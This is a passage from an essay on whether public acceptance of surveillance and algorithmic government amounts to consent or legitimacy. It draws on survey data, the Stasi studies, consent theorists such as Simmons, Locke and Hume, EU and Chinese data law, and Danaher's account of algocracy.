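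Among people aged 25 to 34, 67.6 percent opposed the readers, compared with 40.6 percent of those aged 65 and over. If growing up with surveillance made people accept it, one would expect younger people to oppose the readers least, because they have spent more of their lives among cameras and tracking apps. The age difference does not rule out adaptation, since older people may worry more about crime or trust the police more.

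One result from the same survey does look like adaptation. Although 54 percent opposed the readers, nearly 60 percent wanted to keep existing programmes, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026). The two shares add up to about 114 percent, so at least about 14 percent of respondents must have held both views.

Perhaps these people had got used to cameras they would never have chosen. They may also have thought it wasteful to scrap equipment the town had paid for, or wanted to keep the readers only if the police accepted audits. The last reason is plausible because many said that safeguards would raise their support. Researchers could test for adaptation by comparing similar towns with and without readers. If people had adapted, those who had lived with the readers longest would be the most willing to keep them, even where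 the readers had helped solve few crimes.

The readers also show that resignation can end. Many of the Americans who oppose them must belong to the 74 percent who are resigned to companies collecting their data. Yet with the readers, many people have acted on their opinion:

- In York, a coastal town in Maine, voters rejected the readers at the ballot box in November 2026, according to Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against the technology.
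- The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that also opposes the readers, keeps a database of local governments that have cancelled their contracts or let them lapse since the start of 2025.
- Candidates have made the cameras a campaign issue, as PBS's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* reports.
- In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke stands beside a reader a few times a week and blocks its view with a sign on the end of a roof rake, according to Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*.

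The most likely reason for the difference is that people can do something about the readers. A town council can end a contract with one supplier, but it can't stop the advertising industry from tracking people. People may dislike two kinds of surveillance equally and fight only the one they think they can stop. A low level of protest is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind.

The people who have acted are not a representative sample, and the public is divided on ending the programmes. In a 2026 CivicScience poll, 43 percent of people with an opinion supported cancelling contracts over privacy concerns, and 52 percent wanted the police to give a case number for every search.

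Support for the readers turned into opposition within about a year, in a country where the press could report the abuses and towns could cancel the contracts. Those two conditions have never both held for cameras in China, so stable approval there cannot show whether it is a firm judgement or an adaptation. Chinese opinion did become more critical of facial recognition in shops, which the press was free to complain about.

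### What the Stasi left behind

People may stop objecting to surveillance and still be worse off for it, just as widows near Calcutta were in poor health but did not report it. Evidence on the lasting effects of surveillance comes from East Germany, where by 1989 about one in every hundred people was an unofficial informer for the Stasi, the secret police, reporting on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

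*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compares places with more and fewer Stasi informers. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or rebellious, the paper compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties were alike in most other ways, but their district offices differed in how heavily they relied on informers, for reasons that had little to do with any single county.

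After German reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. Incomes and self-employment were also lower there, and unemployment was higher. Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell had earlier found that areas with more informers had lower voter turnout, less involvement in organisations and fewer organ donations, though their study relied more on simple correlations.

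These studies measured trust and income, not whether people had approved of being watched, so they can't show whether East Germans adapted. Many clearly had not, since crowds occupied Stasi offices within weeks of the fall of the Berlin Wall. The lasting distrust may also come partly from people learning who had informed on them, once they could read their own files from 1992.

Street cameras can monitor people without using their neighbours as informers, which fits Xu's finding that digital surveillance is less likely to damage trust. The East German findings are therefore less relevant to street cameras than to schemes like Meritown's, where neighbourhood committee staff report on residents' behaviour.

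## What consent requires and whether acceptance meets it

Suppose a resident of Meritown honestly says she approves of its points scheme, knows how it works, and would still approve if she could opt out. She still hasn't consented to it, because nobody asked for her permission and she never gave it.

Consent can make an act acceptable that would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient, for example, is assaulting him. Many liberal thinkers since the seventeenth century have held that a state, likewise, may rule only people who have agreed to it. Anyone who justifies surveillance by the public's consent therefore has to show that people did something comparable to a patient agreeing to an operation.

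### An act and not an attitude

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons defines consent as an act in which a person expresses her intention to give someone else a special right to act where normally only she is free to act, and takes on a duty not to interfere. If I consent to a friend managing my savings, he may move money he would otherwise have no right to move, and I may not lock him out of the account.

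People also use "consent" for an attitude of approval, and Simmons thinks this second use has caused much of the confusion in political theory. Either the act or the attitude can occur without the other. A tenant who signs a form allowing a camera in the hallway has consented to it even if she dislikes cameras, while a tenant who likes cameras but never answered the landlord has not. For the same reason, Simmons rejects a popular argument that living in a country cannot be consent because spies and outlaws live there too. An outlaw may hate the government and still have sworn allegiance to it.

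For a survey answer to count as consent, the respondent would have to know that it gave the state permission, and the state would have to know who had given it. Researchers promise anonymity so that nobody can know who gave which answer. List experiments come closest to people's sincere opinions, but they are the least suited to giving permission because they hide each person's view even from the researchers.

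### Five conditions

An act of consent can also fail to give permission. Simmons requires that people consent knowingly and voluntarily, and he adds that they must be able to refuse without disaster. Medical ethics and data protection law add conditions about scope and withdrawal. In the case of the hallway camera, they come to this:

- **Information.** The tenant knows what the camera records and who sees the film.
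- **Voluntariness.** Nobody threatens or deceives her into signing.
- **A refusal she can afford.** Saying no does not cost her the flat.
- **Definite scope.** She permits a camera in the hallway, and the landlord may not put one in the laundry room as well.
- **Power to withdraw.** She can change her mind later, and the recording then stops.

Each of these requirements can be partly met. Missing information counts against consent when it would have mattered to the person consenting. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the philosopher David Estlund (2005) gives the example of someone who lends her car to a friend. If he changes the radio station without having warned her, her permission probably stands. If he has no driving licence and she doesn't know it, she has arguably given no permission.

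Consent can be valid even if refusing has a small disadvantage. But refusal can be impossible even without a threat, as it might be for a tenant who has a polite landlord but nowhere else to live.

The most disputed condition is that people can withdraw their consent. John Locke thought that someone who had expressly joined a political community was bound to it for good, unless the government collapsed or expelled him. His view suits promises better than permissions. A patient can't withdraw consent to an operation after it is over, but surveillance continues and the state can find new uses for old data, so a permanent permission would cover things nobody had thought of when giving it.

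### Consent by staying and by keeping quiet

Hardly anyone has ever expressly consented to a government. Locke knew this was a problem for his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which begins from the claim that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under political power. Even a father cannot consent for his son, who is as free as his father once he grows up.

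Locke argued that people can consent to government tacitly. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels freely on the highway consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. In effect, this covers everyone in the country's territory. By the same reasoning, a person who walks down a filmed street agrees to the filming, and a Singaporean who logs in with Singpass agrees to the state's digital identity system.

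Hume replied in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume argued that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining aboard, though he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

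Hume also argued that people can consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Someone who thinks he owes obedience by birth doesn't see himself as choosing anything. People who put up with data collection because they think resistance is useless don't believe they have a choice either, even though nobody is threatening them.

Simmons accepts that silence is sometimes consent. In his example, the chairman of a company tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and nobody speaks when he asks for objections. The members have consented to the change because they know that he is asking for their agreement, how they can object, and when it is too late to do so. Objecting is also easy and has no terrible consequences. Their silence would not be consent if they could object only by doing a back handspring, or if the chairman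 had objectors put in prison. It would still be consent if they feared only that he might not give them a lift to the station afterwards.

States rarely ask their residents to choose between accepting the laws and leaving. Plato's *Crito* describes Athens as offering this choice, since every man who came of age could leave with his property if he disliked the laws. The political theorist Joseph Tussman argued that a formal choice of this kind would make staying count as consent, because an unpleasant alternative is still an alternative. Simmons doubts this, because most people value home, family and friends above all and cannot take them along. For many of them, he argues, emigration would be a disaster, even if only a small one.

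Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends tacit consent without relying on residence, defining it as the absence of active dissent. This is more promising, because people can dissent without leaving. But a lack of dissent is weak evidence of consent unless dissent is safe and might work. In American towns where residents can speak at a council meeting and get a camera contract cancelled, a council might reasonably treat a lack of objections as some evidence of consent. In Meritown, whose regulation lists petitioning the local government as a severe offence, people may not petition only because they know they could be punished for it.

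Simmons agrees with Locke that people who enjoy the benefits of government may owe something in return, but he thinks they would owe it out of fairness or gratitude, not because they have consented. Even then it matters whether they accepted the benefits or merely received them. If a stranger mows my lawn while I am out of town, I have received a benefit without accepting it. Safer streets are usually a benefit of this kind, because a resident gets them whether or not she wanted the cameras. A duty of fairness would at most oblige her to do her share, such as paying taxes for the police, and wouldn't show that she had given anyone permission to watch her.

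### Consent people would give or ought to give

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed if awake. Some philosophers justify government in a similar way, by asking what reasonable people would agree to. This is called hypothetical consent. Surveys are more relevant to it, because someone who approves of a camera network would probably have agreed to it if the police had asked.

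A surgeon with an unconscious patient has to guess what the patient would agree to because she cannot ask. A state that can run surveys can also hold a referendum or offer a form that lets people refuse, so it has less excuse for guessing. The guess also has to be about what people would say if they knew the relevant facts. Among Chinese students, approval of a general behaviour score fell by nearly half once they had read about its benefits and dangers. If the answers after reading are the better guide, they are evidence against consent to that measure. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. When arguments from hypothetical consent do persuade people, it is often because the arrangement is a good one, in which case its quality justifies it and consent adds little.

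Estlund asks what people ought to agree to. He imagines a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. Most people would think his refusal wrong, and Estlund argues that it is also void, so Joe has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. Everyone accepts that consent can be void, for example when it is given under threat, and Estlund sees no reason why a refusal should always count, however wrong it is. The flight attendant also keeps her authority if she makes modest mistakes, so Joe should still go if she sends him for bandages when it would have been wiser to fetch water.

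Something like this may explain why so many Singaporeans supported strict surveillance of people in quarantine. Refusing to stay at home while infectious looks a lot like Joe's refusal. Under Estlund's theory of normative consent, that judgement could imply a duty to follow quarantine orders, whether or not a person had agreed to them.

Normative consent does much less to justify surveillance itself, because Estlund doesn't claim that every wrongful refusal is void. If I selfishly refuse to lend you my car after borrowing yours several times, you still may not take it. A person's refusal of sex always counts, even if refusing breaks a promise. Estlund admits that he has no complete rule for when a wrongful refusal counts, but he notes that ignoring the refusal in cases like these would let someone interfere with another's person or property. Normative consent to authority creates only a duty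 to obey, not permission to do anything to the person who refused. A state that tracks a phone, stores a face or bars someone from a train is doing something to that person. So the theory could at best support the order to stay at home, and the state would need some other justification for the tracking.

The theory also applies only where refusing consent would be wrong, and refusing to join a scheme that deducts points for petitions does not seem wrong. Edmundson (2011) argues against Estlund that no consent theory keeps enough of the virtues of ordinary consent to show that citizens must obey the state.

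### From acceptance to consent in four premises

A defender of algorithmic oversight could still put the survey evidence together with these theories. She would say that people who approve of a system and go along with it have consented tacitly, and her argument would run as follows:

1. Most people sincerely accept the system.
2. Their acceptance concerns the system actually in force.
3. They could have refused at a bearable cost.
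4. The acceptance of most people binds the rest.

Therefore the people have consented to the system.

The premise of sincere acceptance has the best support. Majorities of Chinese respondents approve of public cameras and social credit, and they would still be majorities after subtracting the usual gap between direct questions and list experiments. The premise fails for some other systems. Only about a quarter of Singaporeans accept the monitoring of e-mail, and Chinese support for government use of facial recognition is barely a majority before adjusting for fear.

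Consent has to be given to the system actually in force. Few residents of the cities with a social credit pilot in 2018 knew that it existed, so most cannot have accepted their local scheme, whatever they told researchers about social credit in general. In Singapore, most residents had taken up TraceTogether before they learned that the police could obtain its data, so they had accepted it as a health programme.

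Ignorance of surveillance technology is common in Britain as well as in China and Singapore. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) reports on the British poll that Kostka and colleagues cited. In that poll, 90 percent of adults had heard that facial recognition was used in the country, but only 53 percent said they knew anything about it, and 5 percent said they knew a lot. Among those comfortable with police use, 18 percent gave the technology's accuracy as a reason. Police trials in London and Wales had by then drawn protests and lawsuits, and more than 90 percent of the matches in British trials had reportedly been wrong.

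The best reply is that consent doesn't require full knowledge, since a patient can consent to an operation without a surgeon's expertise. But the patient knows that there will be an operation, roughly what it is for, and who will carry it out. People can hand a decision to someone else only if they know they are doing so, and most residents of the pilot cities didn't know there was anything to hand over.

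Consent requires that people can refuse without serious hardship. A few systems meet this condition. Residents of Rongcheng can choose not to apply, and leaving Sesame Credit means losing a few benefits, which is a minor loss. Most government systems do not meet it. People can avoid street cameras only by staying off the streets. In 2021, Singaporeans who refused TraceTogether could not enter shopping centres or restaurants, and Chinese citizens without a green health code could not use public transport.

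A defender might reply that people can refuse collectively, as when voters repeal a speed limit that no individual can opt out of. This reply works well for York, the town in Maine where voters rejected licence-plate readers. It is weaker for Singapore, where voters can in principle remove the government but have not done so for decades, and it fails for China, where they cannot. It also replaces individual consent with majority consent, since people who lose a vote have not agreed to the result.

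### What 800 people can agree to for ten others

The remaining premise is that most people's acceptance binds the rest. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults with a points scheme like Meritown's, 800 approve of the scheme in a survey. The other 200 include ten petitioners, who complain to the local government about matters such as unpaid compensation for their land. The scheme deducts points for these complaints, which puts the petitioners on the lowest level, under police monitoring.

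If consent means giving someone a right to act in an area that is one's own, each of the 800 can permit the town to record and score only her. If approval rose to 990, the town would still have no permission to watch the other ten. Other people's permissions can't replace a petitioner's, just as 800 willing patients can't authorise surgery on somebody else.

Locke thought that majorities could bind minorities. He argued that a community needing everyone's agreement for each decision would fall apart at once, because people fall ill, have business elsewhere and disagree. But in his theory the majority gets this power only because every member has first agreed to join and to accept majority decisions. All 1,000, including the petitioners, would have had to agree to this. Approval surveys don't measure any such agreement, and most people were born into their communities.

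If all 1,000 really had agreed, the vote of 800 would bind the ten on many things, such as where to put cameras and how much to spend on them, but it would not obviously cover punishing petitions. Locke says that members give up the power necessary to the ends for which they unite. He lists those ends as comfort, safety, peace and the secure enjoyment of property. A complaint about unpaid compensation threatens none of them, and it may be the petitioner's only way of protecting her property. People who agree to abide by majority decisions also usually expect to be able to argue against them, and punishing petitions takes that ability away from the people who have the most to argue about.

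The 800 may not even support that rule. When Liu asked urban adults in China about particular measures, 49 percent supported recording protests and petitions. At that rate, 490 people in the town would support such recording, just short of a majority, although 800 say they approve of the scheme as a whole.

A survey may also miss the petitioners altogether. If researchers question 100 residents at random, each of the ten petitioners has a 90 percent chance of being left out, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). The survey would still correctly show about 80 percent approval.

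One objection is that every government binds people who disagree with it. A motorist who voted against a speed limit has to keep to it, and few people think she has a serious complaint. But the limit is probably fair to her because she had the same vote as her neighbours, it applies to them too, and she can go on campaigning against it, rather than because they consented on her behalf. The points scheme gives the ten petitioners none of these protections. The 800 approve of a penalty they don't expect to suffer, and the evidence that better-off people in China support harsher schemes because the punishments fall on others suggests that this is common.

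Simmons mentions another possibility in a footnote, that a government could be legitimate only for the people who have consented to it. He knew of no classical consent theorist who had taken this view, perhaps because it is hard to run a country that way. The town could easily run a points scheme that way, scoring the 800 people who like it and leaving the other 200 alone, much as Rongcheng now does. It can't do the same with street cameras, because they film everyone who walks past.

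### If no state meets the conditions

Defenders of the Chinese system can fairly ask why anyone should hold a lack of consent against China, when no state has the voluntary, informed and revocable consent of all its people. Simmons concludes that in most modern states consent binds only the smallest minority of citizens. Edmundson calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent". Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government but thought it had hardly ever existed. In his account, even the English Revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries admired as government by agreement, was decided by a majority of 700 people for nearly ten million, and the new regime punished anyone who refused to submit.

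Voting does not establish consent. Most voters are choosing between candidates and are not thinking about giving the state permission, and in Singapore voting is compulsory.

The same standard should apply to every country. The two thirds of Americans who accept public cameras have not consented to them, and an American police chief who cites that figure as consent makes the same mistake as a Chinese official who cites Kostka's 80 percent approval figure. The lack of consent doesn't make all these governments illegitimate, but nobody can use approval as a substitute for consent.

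Some systems also come closer to consent than others. A state cannot let people opt out of criminal law, but it can let them opt out of a face scan at a library. The table compares some of the systems by how far they let people refuse.

| System | Can one person refuse? | Can the people affected end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rongcheng's scheme since 2021 | Yes, by not applying | Not by a vote, but they can stay out |
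| Sesame Credit | Yes, by giving up its benefits | Not by a vote, but they can leave |
| TraceTogether in 2021 | Only by staying out of many public places | Through national elections |
| Licence-plate readers in American towns | Only by not driving | Yes, through the council or sometimes a referendum |
| Street cameras in Singapore | Only by staying off the street | Through national elections |
| Street cameras in China | Only by staying off the street | No |
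| China's court blacklist | Only by obeying the judgment | No |

A "no" in the table is not always a fault, since a blacklist that debtors could decline to join would be useless.

### Who wants to be able to refuse

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 46 percent agreed that the public should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it, while 28 percent disagreed and the rest had no strong view. Among respondents from ethnic minorities, 56 percent agreed. The institute points out that the technology is less accurate for them, so they have more to lose from a wrong match. This is a milder form of the pattern of the 800 and the ten, because the people who bear more of the risk are more likely to want a right to refuse.

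About 29 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with police use. Of these, 62 percent, or about 18 percent of all adults surveyed, gave the lack of consent or an opt-out as a reason. In the same group, 68 percent cited privacy and 68 percent cited the fear that surveillance would become normal.

But in the same survey 71 percent agreed that the police should be able to use facial recognition in public spaces if it helps to reduce crime. The two shares add up to 117 percent, so at least 17 percent of respondents wanted people to be able to opt out and the police to scan public places. Letting individuals opt out of a police search would be hard, because wanted criminals would opt out and the software would have to scan a face to check whether its owner had done so. Some of these respondents may have wanted the opt-out with shops and schools in mind, or may have wanted consent in a looser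 sense, such as a public decision before the police start.

In China too, three quarters of survey respondents in 2019 wanted an alternative to face scans, and laws in Europe and China now partly meet that demand.

### Rights of refusal in the European Union

European data protection law defines consent much as the philosophers do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so the rule is stricter than in Simmons's boardroom example, where silence can be consent. The regulation's preamble adds that consent is usually not a valid basis when there is a clear imbalance of power, and it gives public authorities as the main example. This doubt about a citizen's "yes" to a government office resembles Hume's doubt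 that a passenger consents by staying on the ship.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A person refused a loan by software alone can ask for a human to look at the case and contest the result. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, when the person has explicitly agreed to it, or when national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most here because it allows a parliament to take the right away from, say, benefit claimants.

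The word "solely" also leaves a gap. If an official approves hundreds of the software's recommendations a day, a government may argue that a human made each decision. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a bank relies heavily on the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, these would have weakened Article 22, but the member states' first compromise text dropped that part. The member states agreed on their common position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating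 stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a new law.

The EU's AI Act bans some systems whether or not anyone would agree to them. These include social scoring that leads to people being treated badly in unrelated areas of life, and police use of live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding victims of abduction. Such bans resemble Locke's view that nobody can become a slave by consent. For many other systems, the Act gives people information but no veto. Organisations that use high-risk AI to make or support decisions about people will have to tell them so. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that a deal in May 2026 set fixed dates for this duty to begin, and Digital Policy Alert lists the amendments as in force since 27 July.

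### Rights of refusal in China

On paper, Chinese law resembles European law on consent and automated decisions. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires consent to be voluntary, explicit and fully informed, and lets people withdraw it. A company may not turn a customer away for refusing consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. People can demand an explanation of a decision made only by automated means, and refuse the decision, if it has a major effect on their rights and interests.

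The facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 go further by barring organisations from making a face scan the only way for people to prove who they are if another method would serve the same purpose. Organisations must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who declines. The three quarters of respondents had asked for this in 2019. Chinese courts had already begun to move in this direction. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had switched its annual pass holders to face scans, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him compensation.

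These rights are much weaker against the state. Government offices need no consent for data they need for their legal duties, and cameras in public places are lawful if they serve public security and are marked by a sign. A resident of Hangzhou can therefore refuse a face scan at the safari park, but not the police camera outside it. Europeans also have stronger rights against companies than against public authorities, since their parliaments can authorise exceptions. Unlike a resident of Hangzhou, however, a European who thinks an exception goes too far can challenge it in an independent court and help vote the government out.

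## What acceptance can show about the legitimacy of AI-administered states

Survey answers might matter to legitimacy even if hardly anyone has consented to being governed. Sincere answers can show that people believe their government has a right to rule, and the sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, defined legitimacy as that belief.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) calls Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only a belief, a government can create it by persuading people. The political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset, for example, defined a political system's legitimacy as its capacity to make people believe that its institutions are the most appropriate ones. Beetham points out that, by this definition, the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen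 in 1989 because of poor public relations rather than anything wrong with how they ruled.

Beetham thinks power is legitimate if people's beliefs justify it, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. His example is the British electoral system. People in Britain believe that parliament should represent the voters, but the system increasingly produced results that did not match the votes. Beetham argues that it was losing legitimacy before many people complained, although their beliefs had not changed. He sets three conditions for legitimate power:

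1. Rulers gain and use power according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that rulers and ruled share justify those rules, such as beliefs about where authority comes from and what qualities a ruler needs.
3. People show their consent through actions, such as voting or swearing allegiance.

Beetham judges these actions by each society's conventions and accepts self-interested motives, so "consent" in his sense requires less than a tenant's consent to a hallway camera does. He also thinks that asking people whether power is legitimate is the wrong way for researchers to find out, because the evidence for all three conditions is public.

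A government could lose legitimacy in Beetham's sense by automating its work, and polls might not show it. Australia's Robodebt scheme broke the rules because it calculated debts unlawfully. Automation can also undermine the shared beliefs that justify a government's power, which can be harder to notice. If people accept a welfare office's decisions because they think a caseworker reads each claim, their approval may not change when the office hands the work to software without telling them. But the belief behind that approval would no longer justify the office's decisions. Many governments could be in this position, since most respondents to IE University's 2024 survey were unaware of any government use of AI.

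Beetham measures a government against the beliefs of its own society, which lets him call a government legitimate even if he rejects its principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* counts him among the writers who doubt that descriptive and normative legitimacy are sharply distinct. But rulers can shape their society's beliefs, and a government that succeeds in this will look more legitimate by his method than it should.

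### Acceptance that power has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust, and that the state must not become as dangerous as the disorder it replaced. It therefore owes a justification to each person over whom it claims authority, and its power to coerce them is not a justification. The Spartans, for example, enslaved the Helots and regularly declared war on them. Williams regards this as warfare inside a state's borders, because the Spartans gave the Helots no reason not to revolt. So the approval of 800 townspeople doesn't justify their points scheme to the ten petitioners it punishes.

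Coercion can also lead people to accept it. Williams therefore adds the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He admits that it is hard to decide what "produced" means. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he suggests that people ask whether they would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it.

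Schooling is a hard case for the principle, because every state teaches children to think well of its institutions. If that were enough to disqualify acceptance, no government's public support would count. Davide Cantoni and colleagues, in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), studied a new politics curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced in different years. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new textbooks thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. The state therefore produced some of these students' approval, but the study did not test whether they would give it up on learning this. Someone might learn at school to value parliament, later find out why the curriculum praises it, and still think it deserves the praise.

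Censorship fails Williams's test more clearly, because the state uses its power to keep people from hearing the other side. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting around internet controls. Access alone made little difference, because few students used it to read political news. But when the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards, and their views of the government became more critical. This suggests that their earlier approval depended at least partly on not having heard the other side, as it did for the students who read about a punished critic of the government.

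Democratic politicians also spend heavily to produce acceptance. But the opposition can answer a minister's advertisements, and nobody punishes voters who remain unconvinced, so coercive power plays little part. A government that controls the main television channels, or uses police data against its opponents, comes closer to what Williams had in mind. His principle allows for degrees, so a survey result can be stronger evidence of legitimacy in one country than in another and still be some evidence in both.

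*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) argues that the principle of discounting acceptance that rulers have themselves produced is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from political life. Rulers have always taught their subjects to accept them, so a rule against doing so may have to come from outside politics. This is a problem for Williams's theory, but it matters less for reading surveys, because no theory of legitimacy is needed to see that approval is weak evidence in favour of a government that has censored the reasons for disapproving.

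Williams asks two things about a theocracy that most of its people accept: how much open coercion it uses, and whether its beliefs are mainly a device to keep the stronger group in power. If the beliefs are not such a device, he thinks outsiders should hesitate to call its way of life a violation of human rights, even if they think the beliefs are false. He defends free speech on similarly practical grounds, since without true information neither citizens nor outsiders can find out what a government is doing. Still, he thinks non-liberal states generally fail to justify their power in the modern world, because people no longer believe the old justifications for hierarchy.

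### The case for judging a government by its results

Defenders of the Chinese and Singaporean governments can reply that people judge their rulers by results. Good results give a government output legitimacy, one of the three kinds that Starke and Lünich asked about in their budget experiment. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished it from input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process. She argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, but that a corrupt or secretive process damages trust in both the results and the participation.

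The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty in about 40 years. Singapore went from a poor port to one of the richest countries in the world within two generations. Parents who no longer worry about feeding their children have a good reason to support their rulers, and they don't need a free press to know that they are better off.

In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends political meritocracy, the practice of choosing leaders for their ability and character. He argues that voters are often poorly informed and tend to neglect people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations. He thinks a large country may do better with village elections, policy experiments at the middle levels of government, and top leaders selected through examinations and a long record in lower posts. He presents this as an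 ideal that China often fails to meet.

Joseph Chan argues in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014) that political authority exists to serve the people and that rulers never own it. He describes a good relationship between rulers and ruled as a mutual commitment, in which the rulers care for the people and the people willingly accept their rule. Acceptance therefore matters much more in his account than in a theory based only on results.

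In *Support for government in China*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that people in the West underestimate how much support the Chinese government has. He notes that even the list experiments found 62 to 77 percent support, while the World Values Survey found 33 percent support for the government in the United States, 31 percent in France and 59 percent in Norway. He also cites Huang, Intawan and Nicholson (2022), who used implicit association tests. These tests measure how quickly people connect ideas, such as the government and pleasant words, which makes deliberate lying difficult. Implicit trust in the Chinese government was similar to stated trust. In another study he cites, Lei and Lu told a random group of respondents that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey. This group did not report more trust or skip more questions than the others.

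This evidence makes it harder to explain Chinese approval mainly by fear. The comparison with the West is less convincing, because an American who has no confidence in the current administration may still believe in the constitution, while in China the government and the political system are much harder to separate. Implicit tests also cannot show whether a favourable attitude came from good roads or from textbooks and state television.

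Judging a government by its results requires reliable information about them. During the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which tens of millions of Chinese people died, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and there was no free press to correct them. Claims that officials are selected by merit need checking too. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that officials who delivered strong economic growth rose higher in the party's Central Committee, but ties to senior leaders did help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Pettit objects on principle that a state that imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate, however just that order is.

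Bell and Chan themselves want more than approval in surveys, and each proposes a vote in which people could say no. Bell suggests that a referendum could make a meritocratic system more legitimate. Chan supports elections, partly because they let people express their acceptance, and would add a second chamber of people chosen for their virtue and experience.

The argument from results and the argument from approval also support each other less than they seem to. If good results give a government the right to rule, it would have that right even if its people disapproved of it, and surveys would matter only as evidence about the results. Surveys are good evidence about things people can see for themselves, such as wages, trains and safe streets, but poor evidence about things they can't see, such as how the police use camera data. People couldn't see most of what an AI-administered state would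 do.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

If good results were enough for legitimacy, better software could have a claim to rule. Estlund describes and rejects a similar argument about experts, which holds that some political decisions are better than others whatever people think, that some people are better at recognising them, and that those people should therefore decide. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher replaces the experts in this argument with algorithms.

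Danaher defines algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information used to make decisions, which limits how people can take part. Humans may keep a role, and Danaher illustrates the possibilities with tax enforcement, using a distinction from the debate about military drones. With a human "in the loop", software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", the software works continuously and recommends penalties, which officials can reject. With humans "out of the loop", the software does everything.

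Danaher worries most about opacity, which he separates from the more familiar complaint that the state collects data in secret. A government could publish every source of its data and still use software whose reasoning is too complex for anyone to follow. An official who must approve the software's recommendations, or who can override them, could then reject one but would have no good grounds for doing so. This matters for the surveys in which most people accept AI only with human supervision, because supervisors who cannot understand the software provide little of the protection that respondents presumably want.

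Danaher judges a decision process by both its results and the way it treats people. Torturing witnesses would be wrong even if it made verdicts more accurate, and a court that treats people respectfully but usually convicts the wrong person would also be unacceptable. If opaque software decides better than people do, the two standards conflict, because refusing to use it means accepting worse decisions. Danaher considers ways to live with this conflict, such as human review and improving people's own abilities, but doubts that they can keep up with the software.

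Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity is not wrong in itself. Secretive rulers act wrongly because their secrecy leads them to violate duties they owe the public, and an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. Volkov concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply less forcefully to algorithms, and that critics need new arguments. But the officials who use government software still have these duties. A minister who buys a benefits system must treat claimants fairly, and she can't know whether she is doing so if nobody can work out why the system rejects people. Volkov's argument is strongest for a hypothetical state with no people in charge.

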